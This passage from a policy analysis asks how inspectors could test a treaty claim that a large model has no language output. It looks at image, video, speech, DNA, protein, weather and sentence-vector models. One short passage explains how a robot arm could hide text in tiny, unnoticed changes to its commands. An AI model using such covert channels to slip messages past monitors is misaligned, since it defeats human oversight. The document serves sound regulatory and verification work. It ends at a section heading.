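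An official list of such a classifier's outputs would contain only objects and animals, and it would be accurate even while the classifier was sorting film reviews into good and bad. The list describes the developer's version of h_g, but anyone who receives the output can write another. However, sorting a review takes a single choice from a short list of labels, while writing a paragraph would take a hundred or more choices from thousands of tokens, each depending on the ones before. Elsayed and colleagues did not attempt this, and their weaker results with ten categories of photographs suggest that the method loses accuracy well before tasks become that complex.

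## Can images, video and sound carry text and code?

Elsayed and colleagues needed a mapping to turn a classifier's animal labels into answers. A picture of a printed page needs no such mapping, because people can read it and optical character recognition (OCR) software can convert it to text. Speech recognition software can likewise convert recorded speech to text.

But readable output alone is weak evidence of what a model can do with language. If a user asks an image generator for a road sign that reads "Madrid 40 km", the generator only has to copy words from the prompt. If the user asks for a sign that names the capital of Spain, something has to work out the word "Madrid", because it isn't in the prompt. This second task is composing, and only composing shows competence in language. Some tasks fall between copying and composing, such as writing a word from the prompt backwards.

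### How accurately do image generators copy text?

The best image models make few mistakes with short texts. One common test, LongText-Bench, uses prompts with 30 to 50 English words, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). *WeLM-Image* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 a score of 98.1% in English and 96.3% in Chinese, while *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) gives it about 96% in both. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) reports 98.8% for SenseNova-U1.5. Scores this high make it hard to tell the leading models apart, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) warns that a model can score well on this test even if its dense text has visible flaws.

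*UltraText Bench* (2026) is harder. Each prompt specifies the exact text for four to twelve places in a picture, such as the title, prices and opening hours on a menu. The English prompts average 490 characters at the easiest level and 2,387 at the hardest. A vision-language model rates each picture from 0 to 100, mostly on whether the text is correct, complete and legible.

| Model | Easiest English level | Hardest English level |
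| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-2 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 97.3 | 77.2 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base (open weights) | 84.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (open weights) | 86.5 | 42.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (open weights) | 18.5 | 9.1 |

These numbers are ratings, not percentages of correct characters, and the judge can give scores that are too high. It gave full marks to a picture of program code with some degraded small characters.

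Stricter measurements give lower figures. Hong and Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*, asked models to reproduce Wikipedia passages of 64 to 512 words on a plain white page, and read the results with OCR software. GPT-Image-2 got 4.9% of characters and 28.3% of words wrong. These two figures are compatible, because if one character in 20 is wrong at random, about a quarter of six-letter words contain a mistake. The OCR software may have caused some of the errors.

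The disagreement is larger for Nano Banana 2. *WeGenBench* (2026) found that the model drew most of the requested characters, but that only 43% of the characters in its pictures matched the request. An inspector checking whether a generator can copy a page would therefore have to choose the test carefully.

Small errors matter more in code than in prose. If each character had a 4.9% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a 300-character program would contain no errors about three times in ten million. Real errors probably cluster in long or crowded pages, so short programs should do much better, and a language model could repair many of the mistakes.

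### Worked solutions inside pictures

Hong and Zhou also ran a controlled test of composing. They gave image generators 500 competition-style mathematics problems, without the solutions, and asked for a picture containing the full working and the answer. A language model, GPT-5.2, then judged the final answer and checked each step.

| System | Correct answers | Valid steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, writing ordinary text | 93% | 97% |
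| GPT-Image-2 | 73% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-Image-1.5, medium quality | 52% | 62% |
| GPT-Image-1.5, low quality | 1% | 13% |

GPT-Image-2 can therefore produce a picture that solves a fairly hard problem with mostly valid reasoning. Hong and Zhou often found wrong steps in perfectly legible writing, so poor lettering doesn't explain all the mistakes.

The last two rows come from the same model at different quality settings. An inspector who tested only the low setting would have concluded that the model could hardly do mathematics. Gemini's answers were right much more often than its steps. That could be because a language model worked out the answers first and the image generator then made up the steps, but the test looked only at the finished pictures, so it can't confirm this.

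A limited search found no comparable test in which researchers extracted code from generated images and ran it. Whether image generators can compose working code therefore remains an open question.

### Sora 2 and the prompt rewriter

Video generators are worse at copying text. In *VTR-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them 300 prompts for ten-second videos with several pieces of text. The best, Alibaba's Wan 3.0, had a word error rate of 25%. MiniMax H3 had 45%, and most of the others were close to the maximum of 100%.

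Even so, a video generator appeared to compose well a year earlier. *Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's Sora 2 on questions from standard language-model benchmarks. Sora 2 received each question as text and as a picture, and had to make a video that showed the solution in writing while a voice spoke only the final answer. GPT-4o graded the last frame and a transcript of the voice separately.

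| Test | Sora 2, last frame | Sora 2, spoken answer | GPT-5, text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67.0% | 92.0% | 99.0% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 38.3% | 46.7% | 95.0% |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 67.6% | 75.7% | 67.5% |
| MMMU (university subjects with pictures) | 38.3% | 69.2% | 77.0% |

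The scores in the paper's abstract, 92% on MATH and 69.2% on MMMU, are for spoken answers. Sora 2 did about as well on new versions of the maths problems with different numbers, so it had not simply memorised the originals.

The written solutions were much less convincing. The researchers examined 115 cases in which both the written and spoken answers were correct. Only 16 of the written solutions were completely correct, and 50 were unreadable or had faulty logic.

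They suspected that the answers came from a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands a user's short request into a detailed description before the video generator receives it. Outsiders can't turn off Sora 2's rewriter, so the researchers used an earlier Alibaba model, Wan 2.5, whose rewriter can be turned off. When they turned it off, the share of questions for which the last frame of its videos showed the right answer fell from 78.4% to 0% on GSM8K and from 47% to 2% on MMMU.

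This shows that Wan 2.5's generator was copying what the rewriter had composed. Applying the same explanation to Sora 2 is only an inference from another company's model, though Sora 2's combination of correct answers and garbled working fits it well.

A rule about what "the model" can output could therefore refer to the video generator or to the whole service, and the two readings can give opposite results. Suppose a developer wants an exemption to train a video generator with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the inspector tests the developer's public service, the generator will seem to solve equations, although a language model from a different training run is solving them. If the inspector tests only the generator, the generator may correctly pass, and the developer can then connect it to any language model and sell a service that writes solutions. A treaty that limits training would need the test of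 the generator and would treat the language model as a separate case, while a rule about products would need the test of the service.

### Where does the composing happen?

In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this separation on a much larger set of systems. They made picture cards, each with a printed question and an empty answer box, and gave every generator the same instruction to complete the task on the card. The tasks ranged from copying a string of characters to arithmetic and factual questions.

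The researchers compared three conditions in systems whose rewriter they could control: no rewriter, the rewriter's full prompt, and that prompt with the answer deleted.

| Generator | No rewriter | Full prompt | Answer deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (images) | 0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| FLUX.3-klein (images) | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| MiniMax H3 (video) | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0% |

The third column makes this better evidence than the Wan 2.5 test. A rewriter also makes a prompt clearer and more detailed, but those changes didn't help when only the answer was missing, so they don't explain the improvement.

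The zeros in the first column are hard to interpret because the image generators also failed to copy strings that were plainly visible on the card. They may not have understood that they were supposed to fill in the box. To address this, the researchers trained four image generators on the task, using a small set of additional weights. The generators learned to copy new strings with 80% to 93% accuracy, but their accuracy on arithmetic and factual questions stayed between 0% and 2%, even on questions they had been trained on. FLUX.3-klein learned to write new words backwards 92% of the time, but it never succeeded at dropping a word's first letter, a rule it had not been trained on.

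The image-generating part of these models passes at least one test of the kind described in the first section, because modest further training did not restore its missing competence the way it restored Chameleon's image generation. A longer or better-designed attack might still restore that competence.

The complete models also include a text encoder, which the image generator needs to process its instructions. In all four models, this encoder is itself a language model. When Chu and colleagues used the encoders as chatbots, the encoders answered at least 83% of the arithmetic questions and 86% of the factual ones. In Qwen-Image-2.1, the internal states that pass from the encoder to the generator often contained the answer. The researchers read those states with the encoder's own output head and found the first piece of the correct answer among the ten most probable tokens for 140 of 150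 factual questions, but the generator wrote none of these answers.

So a company could download such a model, ignore the part that generates images, and chat with the part that processes its input. The competence claim is therefore true only of the image route, not the weights as a whole.

Models that generate text and images in one network show the same gap between their text and their pictures. When SenseNova reasoned in text before drawing, the picture was correct in 287 of the 290 cases where the reasoning contained the answer, and in one of the ten where it didn't. Emu3.5, which emits text and image codes from a single head, included the right answer in 34% of its text replies but in almost none of its pictures. If a developer deleted the text rows from a model like this, it probably couldn't use its image codes to write those answers instead, at least without much more training.

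GPT-Image-2.5, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Nano Banana 2.1 scored between 92% and 98% on the cards. Their language models always run, so nobody outside the companies can test the image generators alone. OpenAI's documentation describes a language model that revises the prompt, and Google's describes Gemini image models that reason in text before generating an image.

### Models that learn language from pixels

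The failure of current image generators doesn't mean that pixels are unsuitable for composing text. Researchers have trained models to do it.

An early example is PIXEL, a model from *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022). A program draws the training text as a long, thin image of up to 529 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels, and the model learns to reconstruct hidden patches from the visible ones. To fill a gap in "the cat sat on the ___", it has to draw letters that form a plausible word, so it learns something about language without a vocabulary. *Pixology* (2024) found that PIXEL's lower layers mostly represent how the text looks, while higher layers represent progressively more grammar and meaning.

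PIXEL could fill gaps but wasn't built to write continuously. *PIXAR* (2024) describes a successor that generates text as pixels. This model came close to the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2 on some question-answering tests but performed worse than more advanced models that use tokens.

Chu and colleagues trained newer pixel-only models with 7.6 million to 458 million weights and no text tokens, text encoder or rewriter. Each model receives a picture of a problem and generates the next picture by flow matching. It can write one step of the solution in the new picture, then use that picture as its next input and only memory, and continue until it has written an answer.

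A model with 130 million weights solved 78.6% of unseen word problems this way, but only 1.2% when it had to draw the answer at once. Errors in single steps fell predictably, by about 22% with each doubling of the number of weights. These models are narrow and far from a general chatbot, because they learned from artificial problems in a fixed font and their factual questions concern 300 invented people. But they can combine what they learned, and the vocabulary claim is true of all of them.

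A vocabulary rule would exempt a larger model of the same kind. Nobody has shown that the method could match current language models. Doing so would probably be expensive, but an exemption worth billions of dollars might still make it attractive.

*DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) compresses a picture of a page into a small number of visual tokens, from which a language model writes out the text. About 97% of the output is correct at ratios of up to ten text tokens per visual token, or about 100 visual tokens for a page of 1,000 text tokens. Accuracy falls at higher ratios. The model takes images as input but writes its output with an ordinary text vocabulary, so it provides no evidence that a model can write text as images.

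Some of its success may also come from the language model's ability to predict likely text. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested one of DeepSeek-OCR's modes on increasingly long passages. At 2,500 tokens it made one small mistake. At 3,000 it invented part of a sentence, and at 3,500 it produced repeated phrases unrelated to the page. Fluent output therefore doesn't prove that the visual tokens contained the text.

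### Speech without text

A model can also learn a language by listening. Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*, built a system from three parts and trained it without any text or labels:

1. An encoder turns speech into a sequence of units from a list of 50, 100 or 200 sounds that it discovered by itself.
2. A language model learns to predict the next unit.
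3. A decoder turns the predicted units into a sound wave.

A short spoken phrase might become the units 17, 17, 62, 8, 41. None of these units stands for a word, and the researchers call the sequence "pseudo-text". Some versions of the system performed nearly as well as comparable systems that used text.

A year later, *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2022) presented a textless model trained on 2,000 hours of telephone-style conversation, with each speaker on a separate channel. The model generated both sides of a dialogue, including laughter, and its speakers took turns more naturally than those of a system that worked through text. Natural conversation isn't evidence of broad knowledge, though, because 2,000 hours at 150 words per minute is only about 18 million words, while large language models learn from trillions of tokens.

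The current speech models described in earlier sections, such as AR-Omni and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, use text. But the older experiments show that a speech model doesn't have to contain a text component that an inspector could find and remove.

As a signal, speech is a separate modality from text. *textless-lib* (2022), which describes a software library for these models, points out that they can learn intonation, laughter and a speaker's identity, which a transcript mostly loses. But the words in a spoken sentence are the same words that a person could write down. A spoken recipe or proof is as useful as a written one, and speech recognition can convert it to text at almost no cost. The definition of natural language in the first section includes spoken languages, so spoken words should count, as they do under the EU's criterion.

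The same kinds of sound codes can represent an engine, a violin or a sentence, so a sound model doesn't necessarily output language. An inspector would have to listen to the output to tell, because the codes look much the same in each case.

### Could a rule count any legible text as language?

A drafter might not consider this a serious problem, because the rule could define language to include any words that people, OCR or speech recognition can make out, whatever the output format. This would close the most obvious loophole and be fairly easy to apply. Testers could generate a large sample of outputs and run recognition software on them to look for words.

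But such a rule also applies to models that only copy text. Nearly every current image generator would lose its exemption because it can put a requested word on a sign, even if it fails to compose a single answer. A tool that repairs old photographs might lose its exemption for sharpening the name above a shop, and a model that predicts what a robot's camera will see next might lose it if the robot drives past a poster.

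The drafter could narrow the rule to text that was not in the prompt. The inspector would then have to run the generator without its rewriter and check whether it answers questions. This would test competence, which requires a trained model and access to its parts. The drafter would also have to decide whether a text encoder counts.

| Generator | If any legible text counts | If only text composed by the generator counts | If any component that can compose counts |
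| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-2.5, Gemini 3 Pro Image, Nano Banana 2.1 | loses the exemption | unknown, since the language model always runs | loses it |
| Sora 2 | loses it | probably keeps it | probably loses it |
| Qwen-Image-2.1, FLUX.3-klein | loses it | keeps it | loses it |
| MiniMax H3, Wan 3.0 | loses it | keeps it | depends on the text encoder and rewriter |
| Wan 2.2, an older video model | loses it if a few short words are enough | keeps it | depends on the text encoder and rewriter |
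| Chu and colleagues' pixel-only models | loses it | loses it, if short answers are enough | loses it, if short answers are enough |

The first version of the rule is workable if the drafter accepts that it would exempt almost no image or video generators. It would do little to separate narrow models from broad ones, because the ability to draw the words on a shop sign has almost nothing to do with the ability to reason. The second version separates them better, but a generator could qualify for the exemption even if its text encoder is a fluent chatbot. The third version prevents this, but it also denies the exemption to most generators that follow written instructions well, because developers now commonly use a language model to read those instructions.

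## When do DNA sequences, molecules and number vectors carry text?

Software can recognise the words in a picture or a recording, but not a coded message. The DNA sequence CAGACAGC, for example, spells "HI" if the sender and receiver have agreed on a code. If coded text counts as language, a rule about language output might cover every model that produces more than a few symbols.

### How much text fits into an output?

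A sequence of N symbols from an alphabet of K can take Kᴺ different forms, so it can carry at most

capacity = log₂(Kᴺ) = N · log₂K bits

Eight bits make a byte, which is enough for one character of plain English. An English word takes about six characters, including the space after it.

| Output | Symbols | Bits per symbol | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 DNA bases | 1,000, from an alphabet of 4 | 2 | 250 bytes, or about 40 words |
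| One Chameleon picture | 1,024, from 8,192 codes | 13 | 1,664 bytes, or about 280 words |
| One second of movement by Gato's robot arm | 100, from at most 1,024 levels | 10 | 125 bytes, or about 20 words |

Gato sets its robot arm's five action values 20 times a second, so the arm could in principle transmit text about eight times as fast as people speak.

Computers usually store H as 01001000 and I as 01001001. If the DNA bases A, C, G and T stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, H becomes CAGA and I becomes CAGC, so "HI" is CAGACAGC.

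The way a model divides a DNA sequence into tokens doesn't change the sequence's capacity. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) describes two DNA models, Evo 2 and NTv2. For 100 bases, Evo 2 uses 100 tokens of one base each, while NTv2 uses 16 tokens of six bases and four tokens of one base. The sequence carries 200 bits in both cases.

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the sender can choose every symbol freely. A sender controlling a robot arm has less freedom, because the arm also has to stack blocks. But the sender could hide a message in only the last bit of each action value. This would change a command by about 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, which nobody watching the arm would notice, and it would still carry 100 bits, or about two words, per second.

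DNA can hold much longer texts. Researchers have stored whole books in synthetic DNA and read them back with sequencing machines. Evo 2 can process a million bases at once, enough to encode 250,000 bytes of text, about the length of a short novel.

### Is the category empty?

These figures could be used to argue against the whole criterion. Any output with enough symbols can carry text, so every useful model can output text in some form, and no model qualifies for the exemption. Even a tumour detector with two possible labels outputs one bit per picture, so its labels for eight pictures can encode a character.

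The argument is right that these outputs can encode text, but a system that produces them can't necessarily write. A die roll carries about 2.6 bits, so 25 rolls can encode eight characters, but a die can't compose text. People wrote the books that are stored in DNA, and a program converted their words into bases.

A sufficiently elaborate decoder can also read text into anything. Suppose a model emits TTGA, which is 11111000 in the code above, and someone wants it to mean H. Flipping the bits marked by 1s in the key 10110000 gives 01001000, or H. Such a key exists for every output and every message of the same length. With the right key, half an hour of Gato's arm movements could be decoded as *Hamlet*, but the key would be as long as the play and would supply all of its words.

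A fair condition has to rule out such cases without letting real coded text escape. Let x be the model's input, f the model and D the decoder, so that

text = D(f(x))

The output should count as language if D is simple and fixed before anyone sees the output, and if the text depends on x the way an answer depends on a question.

A simple decoder can convert its input into characters but can't compose text itself. For example, a table that converts groups of four bases into characters produces gibberish from random bases, whereas a decoder containing a language model might produce fluent sentences from them. Fixing the decoder in advance rules out the *Hamlet* key. The dependence on x rules out stored books and stock phrases, such as "Picking up the cup" in the first section.

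Some models that emit only DNA letters would meet this condition. Suppose a company converts a large collection of English text into bases with the code above and trains a network on the result. The network's vocabulary has four tokens, A, C, G and T. If a user asks a question in the code, the network answers in the code, and a 256-entry table turns the answer into English. The vocabulary claim is true of this network, since no token stands for a piece of language, but the competence claim is false. A word takes about 24 tokens instead of one or two, but someone who saw only the list of tokens couldn't distinguish this network from a real DNA model.

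### Evo 2 has the letters but not the language

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They trained the largest version, which has 40 billion weights, to predict the next base in 9.3 trillion bases of DNA from all domains of life. They estimate that training took 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so a model like this would need an exemption.

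Evo 2 needs only four tokens to write DNA, but it has many more. Its training data was "byte-tokenized", which means that each character enters the network as its standard computer code. A is 65, C is 67, G is 71 and T is 84, and the other letters have codes too, such as 72 for H. *evo2 walkthrough*, a third-party guide, quotes the code that sets up a character-level tokenizer with 512 entries, and NVIDIA's documentation page *Tokenizer* shows a version that accepts any string of text. The model returns a score for every entry in its vocabulary, according to *Evo 2*, the instructions published with the code.

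The vocabulary claim is therefore false for Evo 2. Its output head appears to have a row for every letter, digit and punctuation mark, so it could spell out an English sentence without adding rows.

Evo 2's training data even included some words. In the later phase of training, Brixi and colleagues inserted tags that name the species in capital letters. The tag for the gut bacterium *E. coli* includes the words BACTERIA and ESCHERICHIA. They excluded these tags from the loss, as Gato's developers did with pictures, so Evo 2 was not trained to predict them. The published example for generating DNA also picks only from the four most probable tokens, which will nearly always be the four bases.

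The competence claim is very probably true of Evo 2, because its training did not teach it to predict sentences. It resembles the toy robot model that kept its word tokens but learned only from robot recordings. A strict reader could count parts of its normal output as words, since the sequence CAT should appear by chance about 15,600 times in a million random bases.

Further training on English text could change this. One percent of Evo 2's original training would be 93 billion tokens, or about 15 billion words if each character is a token. An untrained network might learn to write from that much text just as fast as Evo 2 would.

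Researchers had assumed that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights, was related to properties of human language. Arc Institute's update on the first year of *Evo 2*, a DNA model, reports a study in which the model also showed in-context learning and did better than Qwen3 language models of similar size. The result weakens the assumption that a model without language must lack general abilities, though picking up patterns is far from writing English.

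### Who wrote the Morse code?

Brixi and colleagues also used Evo 2 to write "LO", "ARC" and "EVO2" in Morse code, which seems to contradict the verdict on its competence.

The code wasn't in the letters of the DNA. In a cell, some stretches of DNA are open, so that the cell's machinery can reach them, and others are tightly packed. A short open stretch stood for a dot, a long one for a dash and a closed one for a space. The researchers produced each message in steps:

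1. Evo 2 received a piece of mouse DNA and generated several possible continuations, each 128 bases long.
2. Two other models, Enformer and Borzoi, predicted which parts of each continuation would be open in a mouse cell.
3. A program compared these predictions with the pattern for the message and kept the best continuations.
4. Evo 2 continued from those, and the cycle repeated.

With 30 or more candidates per step, the predicted pattern matched the intended one well. Given one position meant to be open and one meant to be closed, the prediction ranked them correctly about 90% of the time. Partners at the University of Washington later synthesised the sequences for "ARC" and "EVO2" and inserted them into mouse stem cells. Arc Institute reports that the measured patterns agreed closely with the predicted ones, scoring 92% to 95% on the same measure.

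This is physical proof that DNA from a model can carry text, but people chose the words and the search program enforced them. Evo 2 was used to propose DNA that looked natural. When the researchers replaced it with a program that proposed random bases, the search still ran, but it gave worse results and unnatural sequences. The experiment fails the third part of the condition because the text depended on the target pattern, not on Evo 2's input. The longest message was also only four characters, although each design was thousands of bases long and had room for hundreds of characters in the simple code.

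### Coordinates and weather maps

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Its main output is a list of three coordinates for every atom, which it produces by diffusion. Brixi and colleagues used it to check whether proteins encoded in DNA that Evo 2 generated would fold and fit together as natural ones do.

A protein with 3,000 atoms has 9,000 coordinates. If each could take any of 100,000 values, the formula would give a capacity of about 19,000 bytes, or some 3,000 words. The real capacity is much smaller because atoms have to keep certain distances from their neighbours. A user could still get a word into the result. Biologists write proteins with 20 letters, so MESSAGE is a valid protein, but it would appear in the result file only because the file copies the sequence the user typed. AlphaFold 3 has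 no vocabulary at its output and was not trained to predict text, so all three claims are true of it.

The same goes for weather models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one called AIFS since 2025, alongside its physics-based forecasts. AIFS outputs fields of numbers, such as the temperature at each point on a global grid. A grid with a point every quarter of a degree has about a million points. With 1,000 possible temperatures per point, one field could hold about 1.3 million bytes, enough for the text of two long novels. Forecasts don't contain such text, because neighbouring points have similar temperatures and the model's only task is to predict them.

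Weather models expose a gap in the condition. Suppose an app prints "Rain in Madrid tomorrow" whenever the predicted rainfall there exceeds one millimetre. The app meets the condition as it stands, because it is simple, it was written in advance, and its sentence depends on the model's input. But the app's programmer wrote the sentence, and the model contributes only a number. A "simple" decoder must therefore be more than short: it may spell out what the model emits, but not supply the sentences itself. With this addition, AIFS and its app fail the condition, while the English model disguised as a DNA model still meets it.

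### Function keywords as tokens

ESM3 (2024), a generative model of proteins from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a harder case. Brixi and colleagues list its largest version at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above the draft treaty's limit. The model represents a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function as separate series of tokens. A user can supply some of the tokens and let the model fill in the rest.

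The function tokens encode keywords from biological databases, such as "kinase", a type of enzyme. If a user supplies a sequence and asks for its function, the network predicts function tokens, and a small decoder turns them into keywords. The output is English words that depend on the input.

Whether ESM3's keywords count as language output depends on how strict the rule is. A keyword is a label, much like the word "malignant" from a tumour detector. ESM3 can attach several to a protein, but it can't explain them or combine them into an argument. It loses the exemption on the vocabulary reading if tokens that encode keywords count as pieces of language, but it probably keeps the exemption on the competence reading.

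A drafter could allow a fixed list of technical labels, but would need to limit its size and how many labels a model may emit in a row, since a dictionary is also a fixed list of words.

### Molecules and text in one stream

Other scientific models are designed to read and write both text and sequences. NatureLM (2025) handles proteins, DNA, small molecules and materials in the same stream as text, so a user can describe a task in English and the model answers with a sequence. *SciReasoner* (2025) presents a model with a similar range that can also extract information from text and reason step by step. All three claims are therefore false of models like these.

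A more recent model, LOGOS, drops natural language as the interface. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Speaking the Language of Science* that preserving the English of a fixed-size model uses up capacity that it needs for chemistry. LOGOS receives a task as a scientific sequence with special markers. To find a drug candidate, for example, it reads a protein with the binding site marked and continues the sequence with a molecule. It writes molecules in SMILES, a chemical notation in which OCCO stands for a chain of two carbon atoms with an oxygen atom at each end.

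LOGOS was built from language models, although a company could describe it as a model that reads and writes only scientific sequences. Its largest version started from the weights of Qwen3-8B, and the smaller ones started from Llama 3.2. Li and colleagues kept the full text vocabulary and added only the markers, so LOGOS spells molecules and proteins with ordinary text tokens. An engineer couldn't delete all the text rows without also removing the pieces that spell molecules.

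Li and colleagues tested how much the language model's weights helped. They trained several versions of a small model to design molecules that fit a given protein. They then scored those molecules with docking software, where a lower score means a tighter predicted fit.

| What the model took from the language model | Docking score |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | −6.91 |
| only the input embeddings | −6.78 |
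| embeddings and the main network | −7.21 |
| embeddings, main network and output head | −7.43 |

Most of the benefit came from the main network, which suggests that some of what a network learns from sentences is also useful for molecules. If this also works in the other direction, Evo 2 would learn English faster than an untrained network, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

They then mixed different amounts of ordinary text into the later training. More text made the designs worse at all three model sizes they tried, from 0.6 to 3 billion weights. In contrast, developers of robots and image generators found that text in the training data improved their models. A developer of a scientific model may therefore have an incentive to start from a language model and then stop training it on language.

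It is unclear how much English a model like LOGOS can still write. LOGOS was trained on about 45 billion scientific tokens, roughly 0.1% of the 36 trillion tokens that Qwen3 had been trained on. Training the largest version took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual estimate, a fifth of what the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. NEO-VLA lost its ability to write after fine-tuning on robot data alone, so LOGOS may have lost it too. But Anole's restored image generation suggests that a skill like this can be recovered quickly. LOGOS's weights are public, so an inspector could test its English.

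| Model | Interface claim | Vocabulary claim | Competence claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | true with the usual settings | false | very probably true |
| AlphaFold 3 (coordinates) | true | true | true |
| AIFS (weather) | true, unless an app adds sentences | true | true |
| ESM3 (proteins) | false if keywords count | false if keywords count | probably true |
| LOGOS (scientific sequences) | true in normal use | false | unknown |
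| NatureLM (text and scientific sequences) | false | false | false |

So AlphaFold 3 and AIFS belong in the category on every reading, and Evo 2 very probably does on the competence reading. But the vocabulary reading would exclude Evo 2 because its vocabulary includes letters it never learned to use, and would accept an English model disguised as a DNA model.

### Recovering text from a vector

An embedding model turns a passage into a single vector of perhaps 768 numbers. Search engines use these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. The numbers look meaningless to a person, and companies sometimes store them with outside services in place of the original text.

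Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that the text is often still there. Their method, vec2text, guesses the passage and then corrects the guess. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which set out to reproduce their results, describes what goes into each correction. If e is the vector to be decoded, the method works like this:

1. A trained network, the inverter, writes a first guess at the text.
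2. The embedding model turns this guess into a vector ê.
3. A second trained network, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a better version.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the guess stops improving.

In its best reported setting, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). This is possible because the vector has room for the text. By the capacity formula, a 32-token passage from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs at most 60 bytes, while a vector of 768 16-bit numbers takes up 1,536.

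The 92% figure applies to short passages and the embedding models of 2023. The 2026 study tests vec2text on newer commercial embedding models, but with different data and settings, so its results can't confirm or refute the original figure. It also mentions a related attack from 2024 that reconstructed a language model's prompt from its next-token probabilities. The scores a model computes before producing its output can therefore also reveal text, even if the interface never displays any.

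Vec2text is a complex decoder with two trained language networks. Those networks could hardly guess a 32-token passage exactly on their own, so nearly all the information must come from the vector. Exact recovery is therefore better evidence that the vector carries text than fluency is, since the decoder could produce fluent text without it.

Even so, the embedding model has only copied the passage it was given. A model that received a question and output the vector of the answer would do more than copy.

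### Where does a Large Concept Model write?

Meta presented such a model in 2024. A Large Concept Model predicts the next sentence as a vector, without choosing any words. It has three parts, which the survey *The Future of AI* (2025) describes:

- An encoder turns each sentence of the input into a vector.
- The core reads the vectors so far and predicts the vector of the next sentence.
- A decoder turns the predicted vector into text or speech.

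The vectors come from an earlier Meta project, *SONAR* (2023), which gives sentences with the same meaning nearby vectors, whatever their language. The encoder accepts text in more than 200 languages and speech in 76. Suppose the core receives the vector for "What is the capital of Spain?" and predicts a vector for the answer. One decoder could turn that vector into "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and another into "La capital de España es Madrid".

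A newer version of the vector space, *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), matches translations more reliably. In a test of finding the English translation of an Afrikaans sentence, the error rate fell from 5.1% to 1.2%.

Like a robot's action expert, the core has an output head with no vocabulary, and it works the same way whether the user wants English, Spanish or speech. Its original training didn't involve choosing words either. One version learns to make the squared distance between its prediction v̂ and the real next sentence's vector v as small as possible:

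Loss = ‖v̂ − v‖²

Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, changed this. Their core also emits sentence vectors, but during training a frozen SONAR decoder tries to write the real next sentence from each one. The loss depends on the probability that the decoder gives to each correct token wₜ:

Loss = −Σₜ ln p(wₜ | v̂, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The decoder's weights stay fixed, so training changes only the core, which learns to output numbers that make the decoder produce the right words. Such a core learns from text, token by token, even though it never outputs a token itself. Dragunov and colleagues trained versions with 39 million to 1.3 billion weights and report that the quality of their text is competitive.

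It isn't obvious which part of these systems produces the language output. The decoder chooses the words and grammar, and it might write a fluent sentence even from a random vector. But it receives only the vector, not the user's question, so if the user asks about France instead and the text changes to "Paris", the core must have caused the change. The core determines the content of each sentence and how the sentences follow from one another, which is the part of writing that requires knowledge and reasoning.

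Under the strict condition, the core wouldn't count as outputting language, because the SONAR decoder isn't simple. That would be wrong, since the system answers questions in paragraphs. The condition works better if it allows a complex decoder that was built before the answer was produced, is the same for every question and receives only the model's output. Such a decoder can add wording, but the core has to determine the answer. The *Hamlet* key and the weather app still fail, the key because somebody made it for one message and the app because its sentences are already written.

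By this standard, the competence claim is false of the core, although the interface and vocabulary claims are true if the company ships the core alone. Withholding the decoder wouldn't offer much protection. Users need the encoder to give the core a question, and anyone who has the encoder can turn millions of known sentences into vectors and train a decoder on the pairs, as Morris and colleagues did for embeddings. With SONAR's vectors, nobody would need to train one, because Meta's text decoders are free to download.

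## How could an inspector test a claim that a model has no language output?

An inspector visiting the warehouse company can run five checks, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Only the second and third are possible before training starts.

| Check | Access the inspector needs | Reading it tests | Earliest time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Deployed interface | a customer account | interface | after release |
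| 2. Vocabulary and output head | the tokenizer, the output decoder and the model's design | vocabulary | before training |
| 3. Training data and loss | training code, data and starting weights | competence, indirectly | before training |
| 4. Prompts and simple decoders | a running copy of the model with its output masks off | competence, without further training | at the first checkpoint |
| 5. Further training | a copy of the weights, English text and AI chips | competence, after further training | at the first checkpoint |

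### What users see and what the head can emit

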